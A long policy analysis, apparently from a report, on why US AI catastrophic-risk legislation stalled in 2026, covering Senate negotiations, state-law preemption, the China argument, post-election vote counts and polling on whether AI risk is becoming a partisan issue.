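The best chance of a vote that month was in the Senate, where John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk. Thune, as majority leader, controlled the floor. Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee and could schedule a markup. Klobuchar was the senior Democrat in the talks, and the bill needed Democratic votes to reach 60. If the three had agreed on a text, probably no one in the Senate could have kept it from a vote.

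### The September talks

On Thursday 10 September, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Gold reported that the senators might introduce their bill within a week. AI companies and advocacy groups were already sending comments on the unpublished draft.

The optimism lasted about a day before Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported on 11 September that the negotiators disagreed over how far the bill should go. The same day, Reuters published an outline of the terms, which Stan summarises. Companies with the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not settled how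 much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any deal had to make developers work with government experts to test their models.

On 15 September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might get the power to ask developers for proof of reasonable precautions. That power would be modest unless companies with poor proof faced consequences.

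By then Hawley, Blumenthal and Sanders were promoting their own bills, and the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy had announced a "kill switch" bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of them. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive and that President Trump still opposed regulation.

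On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and nineteen other organisations sent Senate leaders a letter listing their minimum demands. The negotiators could probably have met the demands for government standards and independent audits. But the letter also asked for a federal floor that left states free to go further, and the draft did the opposite. The same day, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the midterm elections as "essentially shut".

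On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the talks had stalled and that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated and that "any markup would have to be during a lame duck", meaning the weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

The talks evidently resumed. By late October, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close* (2026), sources had told Punchbowl, a Washington newsletter, that the three senators were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The report doesn't specify whether Anthropic wanted a stricter or a looser bill. If the sources are right, one company's objection was enough to delay a bill that the majority leader was helping to write.

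The lack of a published text probably did more damage than the advocates' demands. The disagreements were already public five days before the advocates' letter. Cruz had cancelled a markup planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. If the committee had amended and published a bill by September, members alarmed by Coxon's warning could have demanded a vote on it, but they had only an outline from unnamed aides.

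### One objection and a voluntary accord

Democrats also tried to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board by unanimous consent, a procedure the Senate uses to pass many minor bills without a debate or a recorded vote. A single senator can block a bill under this procedure by objecting, and Cruz did. Mark Warner of Virginia, who championed the bill, promised to keep pushing for it (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 1 October 2026). Two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate.

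Cruz could fairly argue that unanimous consent is for bills nobody opposes, and that a bill creating a new federal board should go through committee, where members can amend it. That argument would be stronger if Cruz, as committee chair, had scheduled a markup. The attempt took the sponsors little effort and put a senator on record as objecting, which does not happen when a bill dies quietly in committee. But there was no recorded vote, so the other 99 senators did not have to take a position.

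President Trump and a group of AI executives, meanwhile, reached a voluntary accord. Unlike a law, an accord needs no votes, and the parties can revise it when the technology changes. It can also show which precautions are practical before Congress makes them compulsory. But companies can leave, and nobody fines them for breaking it. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, gave President Biden voluntary commitments that included testing models before release. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so a promise to test would not have prevented it. ARI and its co-signers complained that voluntary commitments on transparency "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

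For a bill's sponsor, the main danger of an accord is that an undecided senator can cite it as a reason to wait. The sponsor could respond by copying the accord's terms into a bill and asking the executives who agreed to them for their support. An executive who refuses would have to explain why the law should not require what they already promised to do.

### Preemption

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, divides supporters of AI legislation more reliably than any other issue. In AI policy, it began as an attempt to stop state regulation without replacing it.

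In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. Budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but under the Byrd Rule they may contain only provisions that affect the budget. Senator Ted Cruz therefore tied the moratorium to federal grants for broadband and AI. That satisfied the Senate's parliamentarian but backfired politically. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), campaigners warned that states which regulated AI could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband programme, not just of $500 million in new money.

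Opponents of the moratorium included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states (Inside Privacy, *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*). In Texas, the Republican state senator Angela Paxton called the plan "federal overreach" that would stop the state enforcing its new law on AI-generated child pornography, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a milder version with Cruz that would have lasted five years and exempted some laws on children's safety and people's likenesses. Campaigners said it contained a loophole, and Blackburn withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (sequence from Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*).

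That vote doesn't show that almost no senator wants to override state AI laws, though people often quote it as proof. Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025) names four Republicans who were on record against the moratorium the night before: Blackburn, Hawley, Susan Collins and Rand Paul. With the 47 members of the Democratic caucus, they made 51, enough to remove it. The other Republicans, Cruz included, could no longer save the moratorium, and only Thom Tillis voted to keep it.

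Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025, when House Republicans considered putting it in the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*) but then pulled back. In December Trump signed an executive order telling his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold funds from them (Zero Day Diary, 2026, *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*). An executive order can't repeal a state statute, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026). The group has contested every federal move towards preemption since the order. A law firm's analysis on JD Supra calls the result "managed conflict", in which state laws still take effect while federal agencies insist that existing law is enough.

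Since then, House proposals would have limited state authority less. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's June 2026 draft would have overridden state laws for three years in exchange for federal rules. In November, House members turned to a compromise based on minimum federal standards that states could exceed, an approach the SAFE AI Act also uses. The effects on a state such as California would differ greatly among the four approaches.

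| Approach | What happens to a state's AI law | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | The state can't enforce it for some years, even if Congress sets no rules of its own | Cruz's 2025 plan |
| Ceiling | Federal rules replace it wherever they cover the same subject | FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026 |
| Temporary ceiling | Federal rules replace it until a set date, when the state gets its power back | Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft |
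| Floor | It stays, and the state may make it stricter | SAFE AI Act |

The case for a federal ceiling on state AI rules is better than its history suggests. If California requires incident reports, Illinois requires audits, and Massachusetts adopts its proposal for regular outside evaluations, a developer that releases the same model everywhere has to satisfy the strictest state on each point. Legislators in Boston would in effect set rules for Texans who never voted for them. Catastrophic risk is also a matter of national security, which Americans normally leave to the federal government.

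Opponents answer that this patchwork is mostly hypothetical. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that states had generally restrained themselves because they wanted to attract investment. But that finding dates from July 2025, before California, New York or Illinois had enacted its frontier law, and the Massachusetts proposal suggests that the restraint may not last. Knapp (2026), in *Congress needs an AI framework now*, argues that states are converging on one standard, with Illinois building on California and New York. Knapp works for the Alliance for Secure AI, which lobbies for such laws. His Illinois example supports this argument, but his New York example is a law on AI-generated performers in advertisements, which has little to do with catastrophic risk.

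Knapp wants Congress to drop preemption so that it doesn't "derail legislation that is otherwise needed". But some Republicans support legislation only because of preemption, and without it there might have been no FRONTIER Act. Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* compares the argument to the long fight over a federal privacy law, in which Congress still hasn't settled whether to set a minimum that states can exceed or a limit that they can't.

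One possible solution is to follow the Clean Air Act, which the Center for American Progress cites as a model because federal standards set a baseline and states keep some authority. For new cars, California may set stricter standards with federal permission, and other states may adopt California's standards but not write their own. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of standards. An AI bill could do the same, which would protect the stricter rules that campaigners care about and address the fair part of the complaint about fifty different sets of state rules.

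### Falling behind China

Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the industry, said in an interview that state regulation is "going to slow us in the race against China" (BusinessGhana, *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*). Cruz's committee titled its factsheet on the 2025 moratorium "Investing In AI and Beating China in the AI Race". Gary Peters, a Democrat, expressed the same worry at the September hearing.

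The strongest version of the argument is that American law binds American companies, and their lead in AI is short enough that even a brief delay could matter. Whoever leads would have military and economic advantages and more say over how the world uses the technology. If China overtook the United States, the world would face the same dangers from a developer that Congress can't regulate.

Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* replies that China already regulates AI much more strictly than America does. Chinese companies switched off image recognition in their chatbots during the 2025 national university entrance exams, yet by some reports China had cut the American lead from years to months. This shows that regulation and rapid progress can coexist, but not that every rule is harmless, because switching off one feature for a few days burdens a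 developer far less than holding back a new model for months.

So the objection has to be assessed separately for each duty. An incident report takes some staff a few days. Testing before release is a harder case. The plan that the National Cyber Director's office drafted in May 2026 would have taken 135 days. Even if the American lead were six months, this would not use up three-quarters of it, because the developer could keep training its next model and the government could use the model it was testing. The delay would mainly affect customers. An order that stopped a company from using a model internally would slow development, because companies use their models to build the next ones.

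A committee could ask any witness who brings up competition with China which clause of the bill would slow development, and by how many weeks. It could also ask whether the witness supports limits on selling advanced chips to China. A witness may have sound reasons to oppose both chip limits and safety rules, but should be able to explain why the rules would end the American lead and the chip sales would not.

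The China argument is strongest against a ban on superintelligence, since the US could lose its whole lead and perhaps more. Supporters of a ban need either an international agreement or a good argument that racing is worse than losing. The subject is at least open to diplomacy. In August, Knapp described the Trump administration as preparing to host a September summit with President Xi Jinping on AI risk.

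### The calendar and the leaders

Members of Congress spend October of an election year campaigning. In mid-September some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to postpone the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). The request was a good way to draw attention to the delay, but no AI safety bill had been through a markup, so it's unclear which bill members would have voted on if they had stayed.

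Legislative leaders have a legitimate reason to control which bills reach a vote. Floor time is limited, the government has to be funded, and a chamber that voted in response to every new public alarm would pass a lot of bad law. But the same power lets a leader block a bill that most members support, and outsiders can't tell which of the two is happening.

House members can get around their leaders with a discharge petition, which brings a bill to the floor if 218 members sign it after the bill has been in committee for 30 legislative days. Before the election the House had 214 Democrats, so four Republicans would have been enough if every Democrat signed, and the FRONTIER Act alone had three Republican supporters. But defying their own Speaker is a big step for members of the majority, and many Democrats disliked the bill's override of state laws. A discharge petition works best when supporters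 already agree on the text.

Cruz's suggestion of a lame-duck markup has a discouraging precedent. In 2024 Chuck Schumer and Johnson agreed to pass AI legislation by the end of the year. Then Republicans won the election, and the Republican senators abandoned more than a year of work. They had little reason to compromise when they would control the Senate in January. Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) gives Schumer's side of the story.

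The Democrats won the 2026 elections, so Klobuchar might reasonably expect better terms in January than Cruz would offer in December. But Trump remains president until 2029, so the Democrats gain less by waiting than the Republicans did in 2024. The Republicans have more reason to settle now, before they lose control of both chambers.

In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht advised people who want AI legislation to prepare for the period right after the midterms and get something passed before the next primaries. That seems right, and it makes it important to have finished drafts ready when that period begins, because a campaigner who spends the spring of 2027 deciding what to ask for will have used up much of the time.

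### Committee territory

Each committee oversees particular departments, so a sponsor's choice of department helps determine which committee is involved. Cruz's Commerce Committee oversees the Commerce Department and its in-house AI safety researchers. Hawley and Blumenthal would send models to the Energy Department for testing, which brings in a different committee. In the September talks, the dispute over who should run the tests therefore also affected which committee would oversee them.

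Committee chairs can have good reasons to defend their territory. The senators who oversee the Energy Department know what its laboratories can do, so they are more likely to notice if a bill gives the laboratories a job they can't handle. A bill that several committees have examined should also contain fewer mistakes. But each additional chair can delay the bill, and even one committee can stall it. IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* reports that a privacy bill from House Republicans, who then controlled the chamber, got stuck in the Energy and Commerce Committee with no timetable.

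There is no good evidence that a dispute between committees stopped the September talks. Such a dispute is more of a risk in 2027, when new chairs take over and several members want a dedicated AI committee. A sponsor can reduce the risk by giving the main duties to one department and asking the chairs of the other committees for amendments before introducing the bill.

### The defence bill as a vehicle

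A sponsor who can't get floor time can try to attach a proposal to a bill that Congress is sure to pass. The usual choice is the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Legislators have repeatedly tried to add AI proposals to it, including preemption in 2025 and an exemption from antitrust law in 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Such an exemption could matter for safety because companies that agree to slow down together may otherwise be breaking antitrust law.

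The practice has critics. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, objected to adding export controls on AI chips, arguing that they would hurt the American chip industry. A more general objection is that a provision added this way may never get its own markup, and the final vote doesn't show where members stand on it, because members don't want to vote against soldiers' pay. People who were glad preemption was kept out of the 2025 bill should be uneasy about using the 2026 bill to pass a safety rule they like.

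The 8 December 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) shows that a defence bill can cover much more than defence. Its nine divisions include one on water projects and another on forests. None is devoted to AI, although the bill includes a small pilot programme on data security for AI systems. Rules for frontier AI or preemption of state law could each be a single section under "Other Matters", so the division titles aren't enough to tell whether either was included. An aide can check by searching the full text for "artificial intelligence" and "State law" before the vote.

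### The votes from January 2027

The Democratic caucus won 56 Senate seats, including two independents, one of them Sanders. In the House, Democrats had won at least 260 seats by 5 December and could finish with 262. *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* (Stevenson, 2026) makes the same count with an earlier House estimate of 259.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic caucus | Republicans needed |
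|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260–262 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260–262 | 28–30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

These figures assume that everyone votes and that every Democrat votes yes. A bill would still need four Republican votes. Thune, Cruz, Hawley and Kennedy have all negotiated, sponsored or announced an AI safety bill and will still be senators in January, but they have backed three different bills. Collins, who helped defeat the moratorium, lost her seat in November, and Tillis and Joni Ernst are retiring.

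Democrats may not be united either. If five progressives thought a bill too weak, its sponsors would need nine Republicans instead of four. But Sarah Binder, a political scientist who studies Senate gridlock, told Stevenson that a bill rewritten to win four Republicans might attract a dozen or more, because so few senators sit near the middle. A dozen would be enough to override a veto in the Senate, though senators who vote for a bill don't always vote to override their own party's president.

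The House would then need 28 to 30 Republicans, about one in six. The new caucus on AI safety has seven Republicans. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, who studies Congress and the presidency, told Stevenson that overrides no longer look inconceivable, because Trump is at about his weakest. He was thinking mainly of bills that take power back from the president, but an AI safety bill would more likely give the executive branch new powers. Democrats could use a budget bill to avoid the 60-vote rule, but it would have to satisfy the Byrd Rule, and Trump could still veto it.

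It is therefore much easier to pass a bill that Trump will sign than one he won't. His executive order shows that he wants AI legislation to stop states from regulating AI. Democrats could offer some preemption in return for binding federal duties, but each concession would lose them votes on their own side. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat in 2025, led the effort with Blackburn to remove the moratorium, and would be in line to replace Cruz as chair if she is still the senior Democrat. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the midterms could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. A federal floor would produce that result, if four Republican senators and the president can accept it.

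## Keeping the issue from dividing by party

An AI bill needs the votes of four Republican senators in 2027, and those votes will be easier to find if Republican voters still want AI rules by then. Most polls suggest that Republican voters want such rules now. But Democrats and Republicans once agreed about climate change too, and that agreement ended in little more than a decade.

### How leaders divide their voters

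An issue usually becomes partisan in stages. Leaders of the two parties take different positions, sometimes for personal reasons. Supporters who haven't studied the subject then follow a party cue, a leader's signal of which position belongs to their side. Eventually the positions harden, because activists and primary voters punish politicians who take the other party's position, and people who have argued for a view in public are reluctant to drop it.

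Following a cue is often sensible, because nobody has time to read every bill and a leader who shares a voter's values on taxes may well share them on AI. But a cue can override the content of a policy. The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen (2003) showed American students a generous or a strict welfare plan and told some of them which party backed it. Liberal students supported even the strict plan if they believed Democrats did, and conservative students supported even the generous one if they believed Republicans did, though both groups thought the plan itself had persuaded them.

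Donald Trump has at various times taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same policies, which let Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019) test whether Republicans would follow him in either direction. They told some survey respondents about his liberal position and others about his conservative one. On average, Republicans moved toward whichever position they heard, especially those who knew little about politics. But John Bullock (2011) found that when he gave people a substantive description of a policy along with the parties' positions, the description influenced them at least as much as the parties' positions did.

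None of these experiments was about AI, but it seems cues could matter a great deal for AI, because few voters have thought hard about it. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken in late May and early June. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Voters who think extinction is likely but don't rank AI as a top issue probably haven't settled on either view, and could change their minds when a trusted politician speaks up.

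### What happened with climate change

In the late 1990s, about half of each party's supporters told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap (2011) tracked responses to this question through ten years of Gallup polls. In 2001, 60% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans agreed, a partisan gap of 11 percentage points. By 2010, the figures were 70% and 29%, a gap of 41 points. Falling agreement among Republicans accounted for two-thirds of the increase.

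Republican leaders had also changed their position on climate. John McCain ran for president in 2008 on a plan to cap carbon emissions. Two years later Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his primary by a wide margin, partly because of his views on climate.

The first signs of a party split can be hard to see. Jon Krosnick and colleagues (2000) surveyed Americans before and after President Clinton's campaign for the Kyoto climate treaty in the autumn of 1997. National opinion hardly moved, because strong Democrats shifted towards Clinton's view while strong Republicans shifted away from it by roughly as much.

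Republican leaders may not have started the partisan divide over climate change. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2021) studied decades of news coverage and found that it carried more messages about climate change from Democratic politicians than from Republican sceptics. Republican voters' doubts tended to grow after the Democrats' messages became prominent. If that is right, a warning can become partisan simply because it comes mostly from one party's politicians. Most members of Congress who called for action after Jacob Coxon's resignation were Democrats.

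The parallel with climate change fails in several ways. Oil companies spent years disputing climate science, while the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. A Republican who distrusts large technology companies could therefore respond by supporting regulation or by dismissing the companies' warnings. Climate policy also threatened to raise energy bills for almost everyone and close mines in particular states, whereas the main duties in the FRONTIER Act fall on a handful of firms.

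Climate scientists largely agreed on the basic facts by 2001, but eminent AI researchers still disagree about whether loss of control is a serious danger. A voter who doubts the danger is siding with Yann LeCun against Geoffrey Hinton in an open dispute, not rejecting a settled finding.

*Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), a summary of Pew Research Center surveys, reports that since 2021 Republicans had been more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Democrats had caught up by the latest survey, in June 2025, when the two parties were about level at 50% and 51%. This was before any Republican president had called the fears a hoax.

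### The "hoax" posts

On 14 September 2026, six days after Coxon resigned, Trump used a series of posts on his social network, Truth Social, to dismiss as a hoax the idea that AI might wipe out humanity. He put it in the same class as his two impeachments and the inquiry into his 2016 campaign's links with Russia. His main argument, quoted in *'I am the Hoax Buster'* (Stan, 2026), was a question about motive. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

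Trump also called AI and data centres the greatest engine of economic development in history and argued that a slowdown would waste America's lead over China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Later that day he phoned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was being interviewed on stage in Los Angeles, and told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic and put AI fears in the same category as climate change.

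Other sceptics have also asked about motive, and the question deserves an answer. But Trump's version conflicts with his adviser David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, because the same rule can't both bankrupt Anthropic and protect it from smaller rivals. Calling the warning a "hoax" also implies that the people giving it know it is false. That is hard to believe of academics such as Yoshua Bengio, or of Coxon, who gave up his shares.

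Speaker Mike Johnson defended a narrower claim, saying the president meant that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". LeCun and Clément Delangue would agree, and so would most of the people Trump was attacking. Even Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction at roughly 10%, considers survival far more likely.

In a second, more openly partisan post on 19 September, Trump listed the "decimation, or destruction, of AI" among the hoaxes of the "Radical Left Dumocrats" and traced it to a campaign against data centres (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the AI backlash is a Democratic hoax*). The post gave Republican voters a clear signal that worrying about AI was something Democrats did.

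### The Republican response

A cue is stronger when the rest of the party repeats it, and many Republicans didn't repeat Trump's. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously, and Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) relays several of their comments. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America". Senator Thom Tillis said, "It's not a hoax". Representative Ralph Norman also rejected the word "hoax", and Representative Jeff Van Drew said lawmakers shouldn't be "cavalier".

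Senator John Kennedy spoke of "the Terminator risk", the possibility that AI systems become something like an independent species that no longer works for people. This is close to what the scientists mean by loss of control. Senator Josh Hawley and Representative Nick Langworthy argued that Congress has a legitimate role in regulation.

These remarks matter, but their importance is easy to overstate. Congress had about 270 Republicans, and those who agree to talk to MS NOW about disagreeing with the president are not a random sample. Tillis was retiring and had little to lose. Most of the quotations also express concern without committing the speaker to a bill (Hawley's and Kennedy's are exceptions), so they count only as attention on the scale of uptake.

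Other Republicans, including Vice President JD Vance, sided with Trump. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes Republicans who dismissed the warnings as a money grab by companies they distrust. *AI safety scare sparks Cap Hill fight over guardrails* (2026), a Fox News report on the website of Maryland radio station WFMD, describes lawmakers divided over whether slowing down would help China. At this stage the party had no single position for its voters to follow.

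### Did voters follow?

Only polls that report results by party can show whether Trump changed his supporters' minds. Several pollsters had asked about AI before September. A memo by Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, cites a Gallup survey on whether the government should keep rules for AI safety even if they slow development. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) covers a national survey from March in which Republicans were slightly more in favor of regulation than Democrats.

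Three polls followed the first posts. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September. YouGov conducted the survey for *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) from 18 to 21 September. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, published *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in October. A positive gap in the table means that Democrats were more likely to hold the view.

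| When | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% | +1 | Pew |
| September 2025 (published) | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% | +9 | Gallup |
| March 2026 (published) | Favour regulating AI | 56% | 61% | −5 | Vanderbilt |
| 15–16 September 2026 | Put safety before innovation | 80% | 73% | +7 | *Trump and AI* |
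| 18–21 September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | +24 | YouGov |
| October 2026 (published) | Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | +13 | Navigator Research |

The polls in this table can't show how much the posts changed the partisan gap, because they used different questions and samples. A campaigner could still use invalid comparisons between them to support opposite conclusions. Between the Vanderbilt and Navigator polls, the gap on regulation swung by 18 points towards the Democrats, which looks like a large effect. Between the Gallup poll and the one taken just after the posts, the gap on safety shrank by two points, which looks like no effect.

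Republican support for AI rules didn't collapse, and 61% of Republicans still wanted more regulation in October. The *Trump and AI* survey also suggests that many Republicans had not yet absorbed the president's view. Of the Republicans surveyed, 77% approved of his job performance, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, while 18% disapproved and 42% weren't sure. A repeated message could still win over those who weren't sure.

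YouGov asked whether the risks were "very serious", so its 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans reflects how strongly people feel. Republicans may want rules as a reasonable precaution while Democrats want them urgently, and a senator deciding whether to defy the president will notice the difference.

National opinion on AI has held steady or moved towards regulation. Navigator found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September 2026) found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. In October, an AP-NORC poll found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). But the national average also barely changed during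 the Kyoto debate, even as the parties moved apart.

It is also unclear which party voters associate with the issue. Fox News (2026) found in April that 51% of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46% preferred Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll, published on 15 September, that gave Republicans a small lead. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage. The posts may have erased the Republicans' lead, or the pollsters may have reached different people.

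A third round of the Annenberg survey would be a better test. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and found that majorities of both parties and of independents said the government had done too little to regulate AI. It interviewed 1,241 of the same people again in June and July, repeated some of the questions, and broke down the answers by party. Because a third round would question the same people, it would show who had changed their minds since the posts. Researchers would still have to separate Trump's influence from that of Coxon's resignation and the election.

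### Opinion without party labels

Cross-national research suggests that AI does not divide left and right very much on its own. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries, including about 2,000 Americans, to compare pairs of hypothetical regulations in December 2025. Each regulation put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or companies, and operated nationally or internationally. Because these features varied at random, they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

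Respondents chose a safety-first regulation 12 percentage points more often than an innovation-first one, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. Left-right ideology didn't shape these preferences. People's sense of how risky and unpredictable AI is mattered much more. The scenarios covered workplaces, policing and war, so the experiment doesn't directly measure preferences about extinction risk.

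A German study seems to contradict this. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, modelled the answers of 1,506 people to a telephone survey from June 2023 and found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought existing policy was adequate. One possible reason for the difference is that the Germans were asked about real politics, including an EU law then under negotiation, and their alignment was measured by how they intended to vote, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg's imaginary regulations had no sponsors. If so, the two studies are compatible, since ideology would matter little until people learn who is behind a proposal.

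### How state legislators have voted

Legislators may divide by party before their voters do. In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) collected more than 1,700 votes cast by individual legislators in 32 final-passage votes on AI bills between 2019 and 2022. Two coders sorted the bills into those that protect consumers, such as a Colorado bill on government use of facial recognition, and those that don't, such as a Utah bill creating a research partnership between universities and businesses.

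Republicans were 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to vote for the consumer-protection bills, after allowing for ideology and other factors. Most Republicans still voted yes, and the estimated chance of a yes vote was 84% for a Republican and 99.8% for a Democrat. The parties did not clearly differ on the other bills. The sample leaves out bills that never reached a final vote, which are probably the most divisive.

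Parinandi and colleagues also found that voting on AI grew more partisan over the four years, and did so faster than voting on other subjects. This finding deserves less weight, mainly because the votes all took place before ChatGPT came out and concern matters such as discrimination and facial recognition, so they don't show how a Republican would vote on reporting rogue agents. The paper's printed formula for party unity would also give a perfect party-line vote the same score as a unanimous one, although that may be a misprint.

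In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) examined 385 AI bills and found that Democratic-leaning states with younger or richer populations were the most active in introducing them. They say some states are held back by a lack of money and staff, and others by scepticism of regulation in principle. An adviser should find out which barrier applies before planning a campaign, because a poor state may want a model bill and technical help more than persuasion.

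### Which concerns divide voters

Extinction risk may not be the most partisan part of the AI debate. An earlier YouGov survey about technology in general found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that a technology would end the human race. By September, Quinnipiac found that 73% of all Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. More of them feared people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than AI agents acting on their own (33%), which suggests that misuse is easier to explain.

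Data centres divide the parties far more. In the New York Times/Siena survey of 1,503 likely voters, which Stan cites, 75% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans opposed building them to power AI. That 28-point gap probably existed before Trump's posts, because the poll came out only a day later. Nearly half of Republicans share the opposition, so the gap doesn't support Trump's suggestion that it is a Democratic invention. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said the data-centre companies had dug their own grave. The House passed a bill on data centres' electricity costs in the week of the posts.

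Child safety is less likely than jobs to divide the parties. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) found that Democrats were the most worried about employment, while Republicans saw more benefits in the technology. YouGov found that 79% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on children's development, and Republicans such as Marsha Blackburn have fought to preserve state laws that protect children.

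Attitudes to government power are harder to place on a left-right scale. In the same YouGov survey, 76% were concerned about technology's effect on government surveillance. Republican governors joined Democrats in defending their states' right to regulate AI. In Navigator's poll, Americans most trusted independent experts from outside both government and the industry to regulate AI.

This may be why independent testing is so popular. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. About three in ten adults call themselves Republicans, so even if everyone who didn't support the standards were a Republican, roughly half of Republicans would still support them. An AI Policy Institute poll reported in the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* found that 76% of Democrats and 64% of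 Republicans wanted a formal government review of the most advanced models before release. Competition with China weakens Republican support, but Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that more Republicans favoured stricter rules than opposed them even when the question mentioned losing the lead to China.

A sponsor should therefore be cautious about adding limits on data centres to a bill on frontier AI. Adding them might please local campaigners, but it would combine the most partisan question in these polls with one of the least partisan.

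### Practices for keeping both parties involved

The usual advice is to find a sponsor from each party, and some evidence supports it. Toby Bolsen, James Druckman and Fay Lomax Cook (2014) asked Americans about an energy law and varied what they were told about who supported it. People tended to judge the law by their own party loyalty when they heard that one party backed it. They did so less when they heard that some members of each party, but not all, supported it. Hearing that the parties completely agreed did not have the same effect.

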